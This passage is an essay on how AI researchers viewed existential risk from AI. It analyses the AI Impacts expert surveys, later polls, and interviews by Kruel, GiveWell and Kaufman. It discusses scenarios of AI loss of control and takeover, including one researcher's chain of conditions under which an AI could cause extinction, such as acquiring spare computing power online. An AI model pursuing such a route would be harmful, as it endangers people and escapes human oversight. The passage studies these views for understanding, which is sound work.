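Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would exist, respondents divided 100 points among the same five kinds of outcome. The median scores were 20 points for "extremely good", 25 for "good", 20 for neutral, 10 for "bad" and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The average for the worst outcome was 9 percent, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), close to the 8 percent from Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors.

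The answers about dates depended heavily on the wording. The combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task, within 45 years. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast was 122 years. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows an even larger gap among people who gave the chance of each event within twenty years. Their median was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations. Dates that experts gave to reporters in 2015 probably depended on the reporters' wording too.

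The forecasts also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who took it in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74.

Respondents were split over an argument for an intelligence explosion, which held that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half thought the argument was probably wrong, 29 percent thought it was probably right, and 21 percent gave it about even odds. Scott Alexander had traced the disagreement about urgency to the possibility of a sudden takeoff, on which the field had no common view.

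For the questions most relevant to the 2015 dispute, respondents read an extract from Russell's reply to "The Myth of AI". In it he warned about capable machines whose goals don't match human values, and respondents then rated that problem.

| Is this an important problem? | Share | How valuable is it to work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
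| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought working on it was less valuable than working on other things. Many researchers accepted some version of the third claim, that advanced AI carries a real danger, but rejected the fourth, that work on it deserves priority now. Only about 8 percent accepted the fourth claim in the strict sense.

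Both answers are a little less clear than they appear. A respondent could call the problem important without assigning any particular probability to catastrophe. The "other problems in the field" included the respondents' own, and most people think their own problems are worth working on. A respondent could also agree with Selman that "a few people" should study the danger and still choose "less valuable".

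Grace announced the results in June 2017 on the AI Impacts blog, where she wrote of "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions" of AI safety arguments. The survey supports her claim about the premises. It supports her claim about the conclusions only if the conclusion is that society should do more safety research, which 48 percent of respondents wanted and 12 percent opposed. She defined safety research to include making algorithms easier to understand, so respondents could want more of it without having extinction in mind.

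The survey also asked some researchers, in confidence, what outsiders who worry about AI most misunderstand, which gave them a chance to state any counterarguments they had kept to themselves. Of the 74 people who wrote an answer, 13 said that outsiders underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, the most common complaint. Eleven objected to the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and ten said outsiders overestimate what current systems can do. Ng, Brooks and LeCun had already made most of these objections in public, so the answers are further evidence against Karnofsky's early guess about hidden counterarguments.

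### The later rounds

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at those two conferences or in four other leading venues, and paid each respondent $50. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that authors from the original two conferences and the new venues gave similar answers, so adding venues probably doesn't explain the changes in answers.

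| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Answers | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, average | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Think Russell's problem more than moderately important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Think it harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
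| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Even odds of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The median probability of disaster did not change in seven years, but researchers came to take work on the problem more seriously. The share who thought working on Russell's problem was less valuable than working on others fell from 63 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2022, while the share who thought it more valuable rose from 8 to 27 percent. Most of this shift happened before ChatGPT appeared and while the expected date of HLMI was almost the same, so neither ChatGPT nor a change in that date explains it. By the fourth claim's strict standard, believers were still a minority, and in 2023 respondents again did not generally rate work on the problem above work on others.

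*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in 2019, between these rounds. It was sent to 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 replied. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, rather than 5 percent. The survey used a different definition of HLMI and reworded many questions, so the difference may come from the questionnaire rather than a change of opinion.

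In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In both years, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause this and a 10 percent chance that it would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, and in 2022 each question had only about 150 answers, so AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be due to random variation. That explanation is weaker for 2023, when 1,321 people answered one question and 661 the other. Vividly describing a loss of control probably makes disaster seem more likely than just stating the outcome.

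Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon", so the 2023 round became the standard reference. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models that round's extinction question and compared their answers with the researchers'. Kauk points out that the models have probably absorbed published polls of experts during training, so their answers can't serve as a check on the researchers'.

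### Field's survey and other recent ones

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many of the experts did not know basic concepts from AI safety research, and those who knew least were also the least concerned.

The 78 percent is a larger majority than any on danger in Grace's surveys, but it comes from a smaller group and a question that is easier to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can agree that researchers "should be concerned", much as airline engineers should be concerned about crashes. Field takes the link between knowledge and worry to mean that unfamiliarity lowers people's estimates of the risk. The causation could also run the other way, since people who think a danger is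 imaginary have little reason to read about it.

Grace's data have the same ambiguity. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little gave 5 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also reported that 71 percent of the first group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. That can hardly be right, because the paper elsewhere gives a median of 5 percent for people who had thought more.

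Surveys of related groups used different questions. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed, though only 327 of the 6,323 people in the group took part. In 2023 the firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors and found 72 percent optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent pessimistic. Optimists can still see a risk of disaster, since in Grace's 2023 round nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave the worst outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

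The most recent survey concerns policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39 percent had preferred faster progress. The difference is large, but it is not a clean measure of change because Grace had not offered "stop" as an option.

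### Low response rates

The most common objection is that 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not answer. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, citing an analysis of 199 online surveys which suggests that a response rate of about 10 percent is normal for invitation lists of over 20,000 people. She also cited a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 that had a 4 percent response rate. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who answered were more worried than the rest.

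Some evidence suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people already worried about AI. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of very capable machines, which limits how many could be committed campaigners. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about those effects gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5 percent.

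Some bias probably remains. In 2024 Grace let people who declined to take part say why, and two of the twelve who gave reasons feared the consequences of such research, such as "long-term" risks drawing attention away from present problems. Like Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom, these people are missing from the averages.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. If *x* is the percentage of non-respondents who would have done so, the figure for everybody is

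0.15 × 58 + 0.85*x* ≈ 8.7 + 0.85*x*.

If fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have said 5 percent or more, the median for all the researchers contacted would fall below 5 percent. A gap of nine or ten points between respondents and non-respondents would therefore be enough to change the headline number. Showing that the field dismissed the risk would take a much larger gap. Even if no non-respondent would have said 5 percent or more, about one in eleven of the researchers contacted did.

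### Sponsors who are themselves worried

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey, and its authors thanked Bostrom "for inspiring this work". Open Philanthropy also helped fund the later rounds. Grace responded that such surveys are easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is paid to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and found no systematic effect on response rates.

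These replies deal with deliberate slanting, but sponsors and researchers who share a worry can also influence a survey through the questions that seem natural to them. Respondents read Russell's argument in his own words without a reply from Davis or LeCun, which probably raised the number who called the problem important. Most still thought the work less valuable than other work, and that result is more credible because they had just read only one side of the case. The researchers have published the full questions and the anonymised answers, so critics can check for slanting themselves.

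### Probabilities that nobody has thought through

A more serious objection is that "5 percent" may not reflect a belief. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey in 2023. Few had ever needed to estimate the chance of extinction, and people may write 5 when they mean "small". Grace raised this possibility herself in 2017, writing that the figure "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something".

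In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Nobody has shown that AI researchers would react so strongly, but the researchers' answers about dates also changed enormously with the wording.

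Grace replied that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave 0 for an extremely bad outcome. She also argued that if 5 percent meant a tiny fraction of 1 percent, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10 percent and above meant. These are convincing arguments against the idea that the typical researcher meant one in a million, but they do not show that the same person would answer 5 percent again a week later, or after an hour's thought.

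Karger and colleagues asked 88 "superforecasters", chosen for their accurate predictions of world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to get more considered answers from experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

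Researchers' record as forecasters is mixed. In survey rounds after 2016, they moved their predictions later for 15 of 18 comparable tasks, so they had been too optimistic about many of them. They were too cautious about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

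The accuracy of these answers matters less for the dispute of 2015, however, than it would to a policymaker. People had been saying that nobody who worked in AI was worried. A researcher who writes 5 percent, even carelessly, does not know of a decisive reason why the danger is impossible. As Grace put it, the answers show that the default assumption of "confident safety" was mistaken.

### Reading the results back to 2014

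The 2016 survey is the best guide to the earlier dispute because everyone it covered had published in 2015. If their views were much the same a year or two before, then at the time of the open letter the typical researcher saw a small but real chance of disaster and thought other work was more valuable. On that assumption, Ng and LeCun held the majority view on the fourth claim, and Sofge, who had reported that genuine AI researchers were not worried, was far wrong on the third.

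But the respondents' views may not have been the same as those researchers held in 2014. By May 2016 they had seen nearly two years of headlines about Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, and in March DeepMind's program had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Many were also new to research, with half having careers of six years or less. Grace's team asked people to assume that HLMI would exist, so the 5 percent doesn't measure how likely they thought it was to be built.

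The later rounds are a much worse guide. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people in 2022, and those were half of the authors at the same two conferences where Grace had contacted 1,634 six years earlier. The field had grown about fivefold, so most of the people who answered in 2022 cannot have been in the 2016 group. A change in the averages may mean that researchers changed their minds, or that different people became researchers. (AI Impacts did write again to people who had taken the earlier surveys, which is the right way to tell the two apart.)

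In 2023, 51 percent of respondents with at least ten years in their field gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, as did 48 percent of those with at least twenty years, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Both groups were working in AI when Karnofsky was looking for endorsements. But they answered a few months after Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds, and the figures don't show how many of them had also changed theirs.

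People can also answer a questionnaire without having formed an opinion beforehand. In 2016 a third of respondents said they had given little or very little thought to when human-level AI would arrive. The proportion was probably higher in 2012, when Karnofsky was wondering why experts said nothing, and many of those experts may have had no view.

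## Interviews with researchers by skeptical donors

Grace's surveys measured how worried researchers were, but multiple-choice answers don't explain why someone is unworried, as interviews can. Between 2011 and 2017, three donors who were unsure about AI risk (the blogger Alexander Kruel, GiveWell, and the programmer Jeff Kaufman) asked researchers to explain their views.

### Kruel's emailed questions

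Kruel had donated to the Singularity Institute a few times but thought its supporters were too sure of themselves. He didn't feel able to judge the technical arguments, so he tended to trust the experts, and he emailed them to ask their views. He posted their answers on LessWrong, where he wrote as XiXiDu. The series ran from 2011 to 2013, and LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* names 36 participants. Most worked on AI, but a few, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, did not.

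Kruel asked when human-level AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. He asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction, and how likely a human-level machine was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. He also asked whether people needed to make AI "provably friendly" before building it. The table gives the answers from his first three rounds, and from Michael Littman and Abram Demski, whom he interviewed separately.

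| Respondent | Even odds of human-level AI | Chance that AI causes extinction | Is safety work needed now, or first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer | 2052 | under 1% | no more than at present |
| Tim Finin | in 100 years | 0.1% | no |
| Pat Hayes | rejects the question | zero | no |
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | 0.01% this century | a little more now, far more later |
| David Plaisted | no idea | other disasters likelier | yes, some ethical system |
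| Peter Bentley | rejects the question | "extremely unlikely" | no real risk for a very long time |
| Hector Levesque | no idea | low | watch for risks, as with any technology |
| Pei Wang | 2030 | no meaningful number | nobody can define the goal |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2030 | unlikely, not inconceivable | ordinary testing, not proof |
| Paul Cohen | no date | near zero | not possible yet |
| William Uther | rejects the question | unlikely | worth a few researchers |
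| Michael Littman | 2062 | "epsilon" | no, it is impossible |
| Abram Demski | 2027 | 0.1% | moderately more |

None of the thirteen gave extinction a probability as high as 1 percent, whereas the median researcher in 2016 gave 5 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome. Part of the gap may come from the format, since Kruel asked only about extinction and his respondents could write "epsilon" or 0.001. But he also told them to assume that the AI was badly done, which should have raised their estimates. Their answers give some reason to suspect that the 5 percent overstates researchers' fear of extinction, although Kruel's sample was tiny and hand-picked. Some of his respondents were also more worried, such as Shane Legg, who ranked AI as this century's greatest risk.

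Researchers who expected human-level AI early did not tend to be more worried about it. Wang, Hall and Demski all expected it by about 2030, and none of them thought extinction was likely.

### The reasons they gave

Hayes called the idea of extinction by AI "ludicrous" because he imagined a superintelligent question-answering system as an unworldly scholar who thinks about whatever people ask and has no ambitions. Uther wrote in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that most researchers were building tools, "not artificial self-motivation". Karnofsky had guessed that experts held this objection but were keeping it to themselves. At least two researchers did hold it, and they shared it when a blogger asked.

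Uther had a more original argument against an intelligence explosion. He asked whether a research laboratory of 50 people has more than human intelligence. If it does, he wondered why laboratories have not designed ever smarter laboratories in a runaway process. If it does not, AI may never get far above the human level either. Hall's answer to another question suggests a reply. The owners of a human-level AI could make 20,000 copies and organise them like Google or Apple, whereas a laboratory cannot copy its staff.

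Littman doubted that introspection could "turbocharge" intelligence, because a machine has to try its ideas out in the world to learn which work (XiXiDu's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*). Hall likewise thought that experiments and data limit science more than brainpower does. This is a serious objection to a leap in intelligence within hours, but a weaker one to a rise over several years. Littman himself gave a 1 percent chance of such a rise within five years.

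Wang compared the demand for provably friendly AI to asking the Wright brothers for a provably safe aeroplane before they built one. He expected AI systems to learn from experience, so people would have to educate them to be friendly. Although he objected to requiring proof, he accepted that AI, like physics, chemistry and biology, could lead to human extinction. He saw no real alternative to going ahead.

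Nilsson's answers in XiXiDu's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* show how little a single probability reveals. He gave human-level AI a 90 percent chance by 2100, and gave it a 90 percent chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years after that. Massively superhuman AI is then about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent likely, so his 0.01 percent for extinction implies that such machines, if built, would have about a 1-in-8,000 chance of wiping out humanity. He may have meant that, since he defined human-level AI as able to do 80 percent of human jobs, and a machine could do those jobs without having the goal of taking over. Yet he also thought awareness of the risks was too low and wanted more work on them immediately. This is consistent with his low estimate, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing seven billion people is an expected loss of 700,000.

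Demski, then a doctoral student, was one of the few to show his working. He told XiXiDu that extinction would be likely if a human-level machine had long-term goals of its own, had not learned to get along with people, found spare computing power on the internet, had a goal that was very bad for humans, and had no equally capable rivals. He multiplied rough guesses for the five conditions:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045

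He rounded this up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to disaster. Then he raised a doubt about his method that applies to any tiny estimate reached the same way. He had multiplied together factors that might reduce the risk, so the answer could only shrink, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them.

### The people who would not answer

Kruel also posted the replies of eleven experts who declined to answer or did not want him to publish their answers. Three gave an opinion anyway: one doubted that human-level AI would quickly improve itself, another called a "provably friendly" system meaningless, and the third considered speculation about AI a waste of time. Four said that they could not answer usefully or that the subject was outside their expertise. Of the other four, one cited an employer's policy, one was not comfortable answering in public, one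 found it too hard to qualify remarks by email, and one gave no reason.

These refusals are some of the best evidence about researchers' silence in 2012. Most of the eleven did not claim a strong objection. One of those who pleaded ignorance added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming", but we can't tell from the remark whether the private opinion was scorn or fear.

Speaking up also had drawbacks. LessWrong readers criticised the answers so freely that one of Kruel's correspondents remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Littman complained that after every robot demonstration, people asked him whether this was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and that the question ended any useful discussion.

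Kruel's questions probably made matters worse. A commenter warned that they sounded loaded and might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments. Kruel later replaced "human-level" with "as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming" and asked about research on the risks rather than about proof of friendliness. Another reader thought the answers improved a lot.

### GiveWell's conversations in 2014

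GiveWell talked to fewer people, but they were more eminent. It wrote in its August 2015 overview of AI risk that its first aim was to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged much with the arguments. It published notes on three conversations, all held before Hawking's newspaper article appeared on 1 May 2014, so that year's publicity cannot have influenced them.

GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) covers privacy and viruses as well as the risks from very advanced AI. Mitchell chaired the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon and had sat on the AAAI panel that doubted humans would lose control of AI. His range of topics is consistent with the view that research on safe AI is worth doing, but it isn't evidence that he expected a catastrophe.

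In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell discussed superintelligence and his colleagues' attitudes to it. According to GiveWell's overview, his main worry was that nobody knew how to write down a utility function that would let a machine weigh its options without risking unacceptable decisions. This is the third claim, that AI carries a real chance of catastrophe, with a technical reason for it. But Russell was already an advisor to CSER, so GiveWell had not found a new supporter of this view.

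Dietterich is the most interesting of the three because he belonged to neither camp. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) reports his view that the AI community was concerned about the societal risks of advanced AI. But he compared AI researchers to the developers of jet propulsion, whose skills did not necessarily prepare them to handle its consequences. If he was right, researchers' silence came partly from believing that the problem was someone else's. "Societal risks" is broad, however, and his later essays show that he thought an intelligence explosion could be kept in check.

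None of the three gave GiveWell a developed argument that the risk was not worth preparing for. GiveWell wrote that it had made "fairly extensive attempts" to find one, including by approaching other senior computer scientists, and that it found the arguments it heard largely unconvincing. This is stronger evidence than a lack of published rebuttals, since GiveWell was looking for objections and its funding decisions depended on the answer. But it did not publish all its notes, so outsiders can't check whether it judged the private objections fairly. It also paused its inquiry when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which all three attended. The researchers with the least patience for the subject were probably the least likely to take part in either the interviews or the conference.

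GiveWell reasoned that if the signers of the 2015 open letter meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they did not, their signatures suggested that they had not thought about it, which was also a reason for concern, because people well placed to examine the issue were failing to do so. The second argument goes too far, because experts' inattention makes their calm less reassuring but does not make the danger more likely.

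### Kaufman's month of conversations

Kaufman came to the subject after Grace's first survey, whose respondents he thought had given "off-the-cuff" answers. On 3 July 2017, he wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project* that nobody really knew why mainstream machine-learning researchers thought work on AI risk was not useful, at least for now, while others wanted to make it a high priority. He spent most of that month reading and talking to people on both sides.

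By 10 July, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he had sorted them into three camps.

- Most machine-learning researchers, he thought, believed that AGI was too far away for anyone to know what it would be like or to make progress on its safety now.
- Others thought that AGI might come soon from systems like the current ones, or that lessons from current systems would carry over even if it came later. They wanted to make today's systems more transparent, robust and responsive to human aims. This view was common among people working on AGI.
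- MIRI and many effective altruists thought that safety needed a theory of intelligence and decision-making first, so that people could build AGI with provably acceptable goals.

Littman, by then at Brown University, was in the first camp. He told Kaufman that machines would probably match people eventually, but only after many conceptual breakthroughs (*Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017)). He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected, and the results he tried to replicate often depended on settings being in just the right range. He feared that the AI-risk community was drawing consistent conclusions that nobody tested against the world. In a follow-up email he objected to treating intelligence as a physical quantity, like energy, that more computation would increase.

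Littman had thought this position through after working on the same kind of systems. He was too pessimistic about what more computation would do for neural networks, which have since learned to write software and prove theorems. His complaint about untested deductions was stronger, and it applied mostly to MIRI's kind of theory. He welcomed research on specifying what people want, and did some himself, but he valued it for its immediate usefulness.

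Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, thought that AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that nobody could productively work on it yet. Before speaking with Kaufman, he had looked at *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei and colleagues on making current systems safer. He thought it was good machine learning but very unlikely to matter for AGI, which he expected to look quite different. This was one of their main disagreements, and in *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017) Kaufman recorded that they tried to work out why Wiedenbeck expected this and "couldn't make progress there".

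### The guess that Kaufman gave up

In *Technical Distance to AGI* (11 July 2017), Kaufman proposed that the dispute was mostly about how far current systems were from AGI. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would agree that the questions in *Concrete Problems* would be very important for safety if current systems had a 10 percent chance of leading to AGI within ten years, and would not be altruistically important if the chance was below 1 percent. He planned to ask his interviewees for their own estimates of that chance.

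A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), Kaufman called the guess incorrect. His interviews help explain why. Some people in the second camp thought AGI was far off but still expected today's work to carry over. Littman, by contrast, thought loss of control would probably not be among the most urgent problems even if AGI needed only more engineering, a scenario he found hard to imagine when Kaufman asked him to suppose it. Some of Kruel's respondents also gave early dates but worried little. How far off AGI was mattered to many of these people, but agreeing on that would not have settled the argument.

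In his conclusion, published in September, Kaufman wrote that he was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but he was not convinced of the opposite either (Kaufman, *Superintelligence Risk Project*, 2017). The views he had heard ranged from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well", and he thought he would need much deeper knowledge of machine learning to choose between them. He favoured slow growth in safety research, mainly to build up the field, because he suspected much of the work would be easier later.

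### Why the researchers were unconcerned

The three inquiries point to different reasons, partly because the interviewers asked different things. Kruel asked for the probability of extinction, and most people said it was tiny. Kaufman asked whether the work deserved priority, and Littman and Wiedenbeck said it could not yet help. Littman took part in both, telling Kruel the probability was "epsilon" and Kaufman that the work was premature. He presumably meant both, so a donor who had read only one interview would have misjudged how much he disagreed.

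Doubt that early work could help is the best-supported explanation for 2017. It fits the 2016 survey, in which most respondents thought other work more valuable. Fewer researchers had thought about the concern and rejected it, at least among those who explained themselves. Uther, Wang and Littman had reasons that deserved an answer, and Alan Bundy, another of Kruel's respondents, had often debated the subject in public. Lack of interest was probably more common than it appears from the interviews, since people who don't care about a question seldom agree to discuss it. Marvin Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied.

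Reluctance to look unserious is harder to measure. One of Kaufman's interviewees worked with him on a written summary until it was accurate, then refused to let him publish it in any form. Kaufman also found that researchers often had a low opinion of MIRI's work and of Musk's recent comments. He worried that safety might become something respectable scientists avoided, as had happened with cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. That reputation would discourage worried researchers from speaking and unworried ones from taking the arguments seriously enough to rebut them.

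People who had studied the case for worry later gave fuller objections. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) discussed his disagreements with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell. AI Impacts also interviewed four researchers who expected the field to solve safety "by default". One of them wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that all four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought sudden leaps in capability relatively unlikely.

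The samples are too small and too personal to support percentages. Kruel asked LessWrong readers to name the researchers they were afraid of, and interviewed Demski because a reader named him. The 15 people Kaufman thanked by name include Amodei, Christiano, Dewey, Krakovna and Steinhardt, who all already worked on AI safety or advised people who funded it. Littman answered both Kruel and Kaufman and was one of the four researchers Naam cited, so three of the skeptical opinions a reader of this debate would find are his. He was still skeptical in September 2025, when he said on a podcast from the Canadian institute Amii that "Programs are not in charge, they're programs".

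## Whether machine-learning opinion was the right test

Kaufman finished his interviews undecided. Karnofsky had also wanted to know what experts thought, but by 2015 he had concluded that the subject had no experts of the kind he was looking for. He later published a full account of how he changed his mind.

### What moved Karnofsky

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more AI professionals. In his 2016 document for Open Philanthropy, he recalled the impression they gave him of their colleagues. Most had no interest in MIRI's topics or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. This evidence was second-hand, but in 2012 he had only been able to guess why AI researchers were silent.

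In January 2014 his team began looking into the subject and talked to a few researchers. By June he had narrowed the explanations for the field's inactivity to two. Either the field had "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or people were doing nothing although action might well help. He guessed the second.

The reception of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind the most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought Bostrom was making MIRI's arguments again, only more clearly and carefully. MIRI had not had much success with them, so he would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and did not find them compelling. Friends in the field also gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's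 points were new to their colleagues. This last observation is the strongest, because those colleagues could not already have had a good reply to points they had never come across.

Another of Karnofsky's reasons was that he had not seen any AI researcher use an argument like his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it mattered. But Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni had all made a similar point in print, and so had two of Kruel's respondents. Some researchers did hold this objection, so his 2012 guess was better than he later believed. He was wrong, though, to think the objection was strong and common enough to explain the silence of a whole field.

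Karnofsky's team sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to the Puerto Rico conference. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The first evidence it gave was the open letter, which it thought made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw "real risks" that researchers could usefully prepare for. That went a little further than the letter, which mentioned only "potential pitfalls". In 2016 Karnofsky was more careful, writing that the letter was "broad in its statements" and that he had not taken it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Based on everything he knew, including what he had heard from the conference, he concluded that his guesses about "strong latent counterarguments" had been falsified.

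"Falsified" is too strong for this evidence. Outsiders cannot check the private reports he heard from the conference, and the best-known doubters did not attend. Their published essays support only the weaker conclusion that they had objections but no refutation.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about the technology. In 2012 he had thought that people would generally be able to see how an AI system reached its conclusions, and that agents were unlikely to be easier to build than tools. He then learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning. Both methods seemed to make it extremely hard to see why a program does what it does, and reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. This change of mind did not depend on who endorsed what, and it removed much of the support for his favourite objection.

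Karnofsky did not immediately put a lot of money into the cause. In the March 2015 update, AI ranked below biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological weapons, and alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. His team could not tell whether Musk's $10 million had left anything useful to fund. A donor who waits for endorsements risks seeing the case for a cause just as it stops being neglected. Karnofsky later wrote that this might have happened to him, because the events that convinced him might have convinced others too.

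In a progress report that September, GiveWell said the team's search for a biosecurity specialist had suffered because the team had since spent so much time on its grant to the Future of Life Institute. It had also raised the priority of AI. Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for 2016. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

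### A question without a field

Karnofsky now explained the silence by saying that no field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. In his view, the question mixes technical and social considerations, has little to do with any recognisable near-term problem, and does not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. He did not think anyone clearly qualified as an expert on it. Strikingly, given his 2012 post, he also knew of no one who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

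He tested this explanation himself. Earlier in 2016, writing for the grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, he described asking 35 AI researchers his team did not know well to talk, with particular effort to find skeptics. The team had talked to 25 so far, about three quarters of them senior. Most seemed to have spent little time on the question. The team met fewer strong skeptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk. Those refusals make the count of skeptics unreliable, but they do not change the finding that most interviewees had given the subject little time.

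A researcher who started out inside the field had made the same inference as Karnofsky. *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023) describes how its writer knew the arguments about power-seeking AI before 2012 but assumed that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, the writer thought the main reasons were cultural and historical, such as earlier waves of hype that had come to nothing. This is one worried person's view, but it shows how a field can stay calm without anyone having a reason, if each researcher assumes that some colleague has the counterargument.

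### How far he was mistaken

Karnofsky ended his 2016 document by asking how far he had been mistaken, as distinct from wrong. He asked whether he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, and whether he had held on to his views for bad reasons, such as not wanting to associate with low-status people or failing to understand the arguments he rejected.

It did not feel that way to him, though he knew of no good way to check. He had discussed the ideas at length with their defenders, and new observations had changed his mind gradually. He did not claim that his old views had been the best available at the time, and he thought many people had educated themselves better with comparable time and effort. He did not necessarily consider readers who still held his old view unreasonable, and he thought it "very possible" that his new views were at least as flawed.

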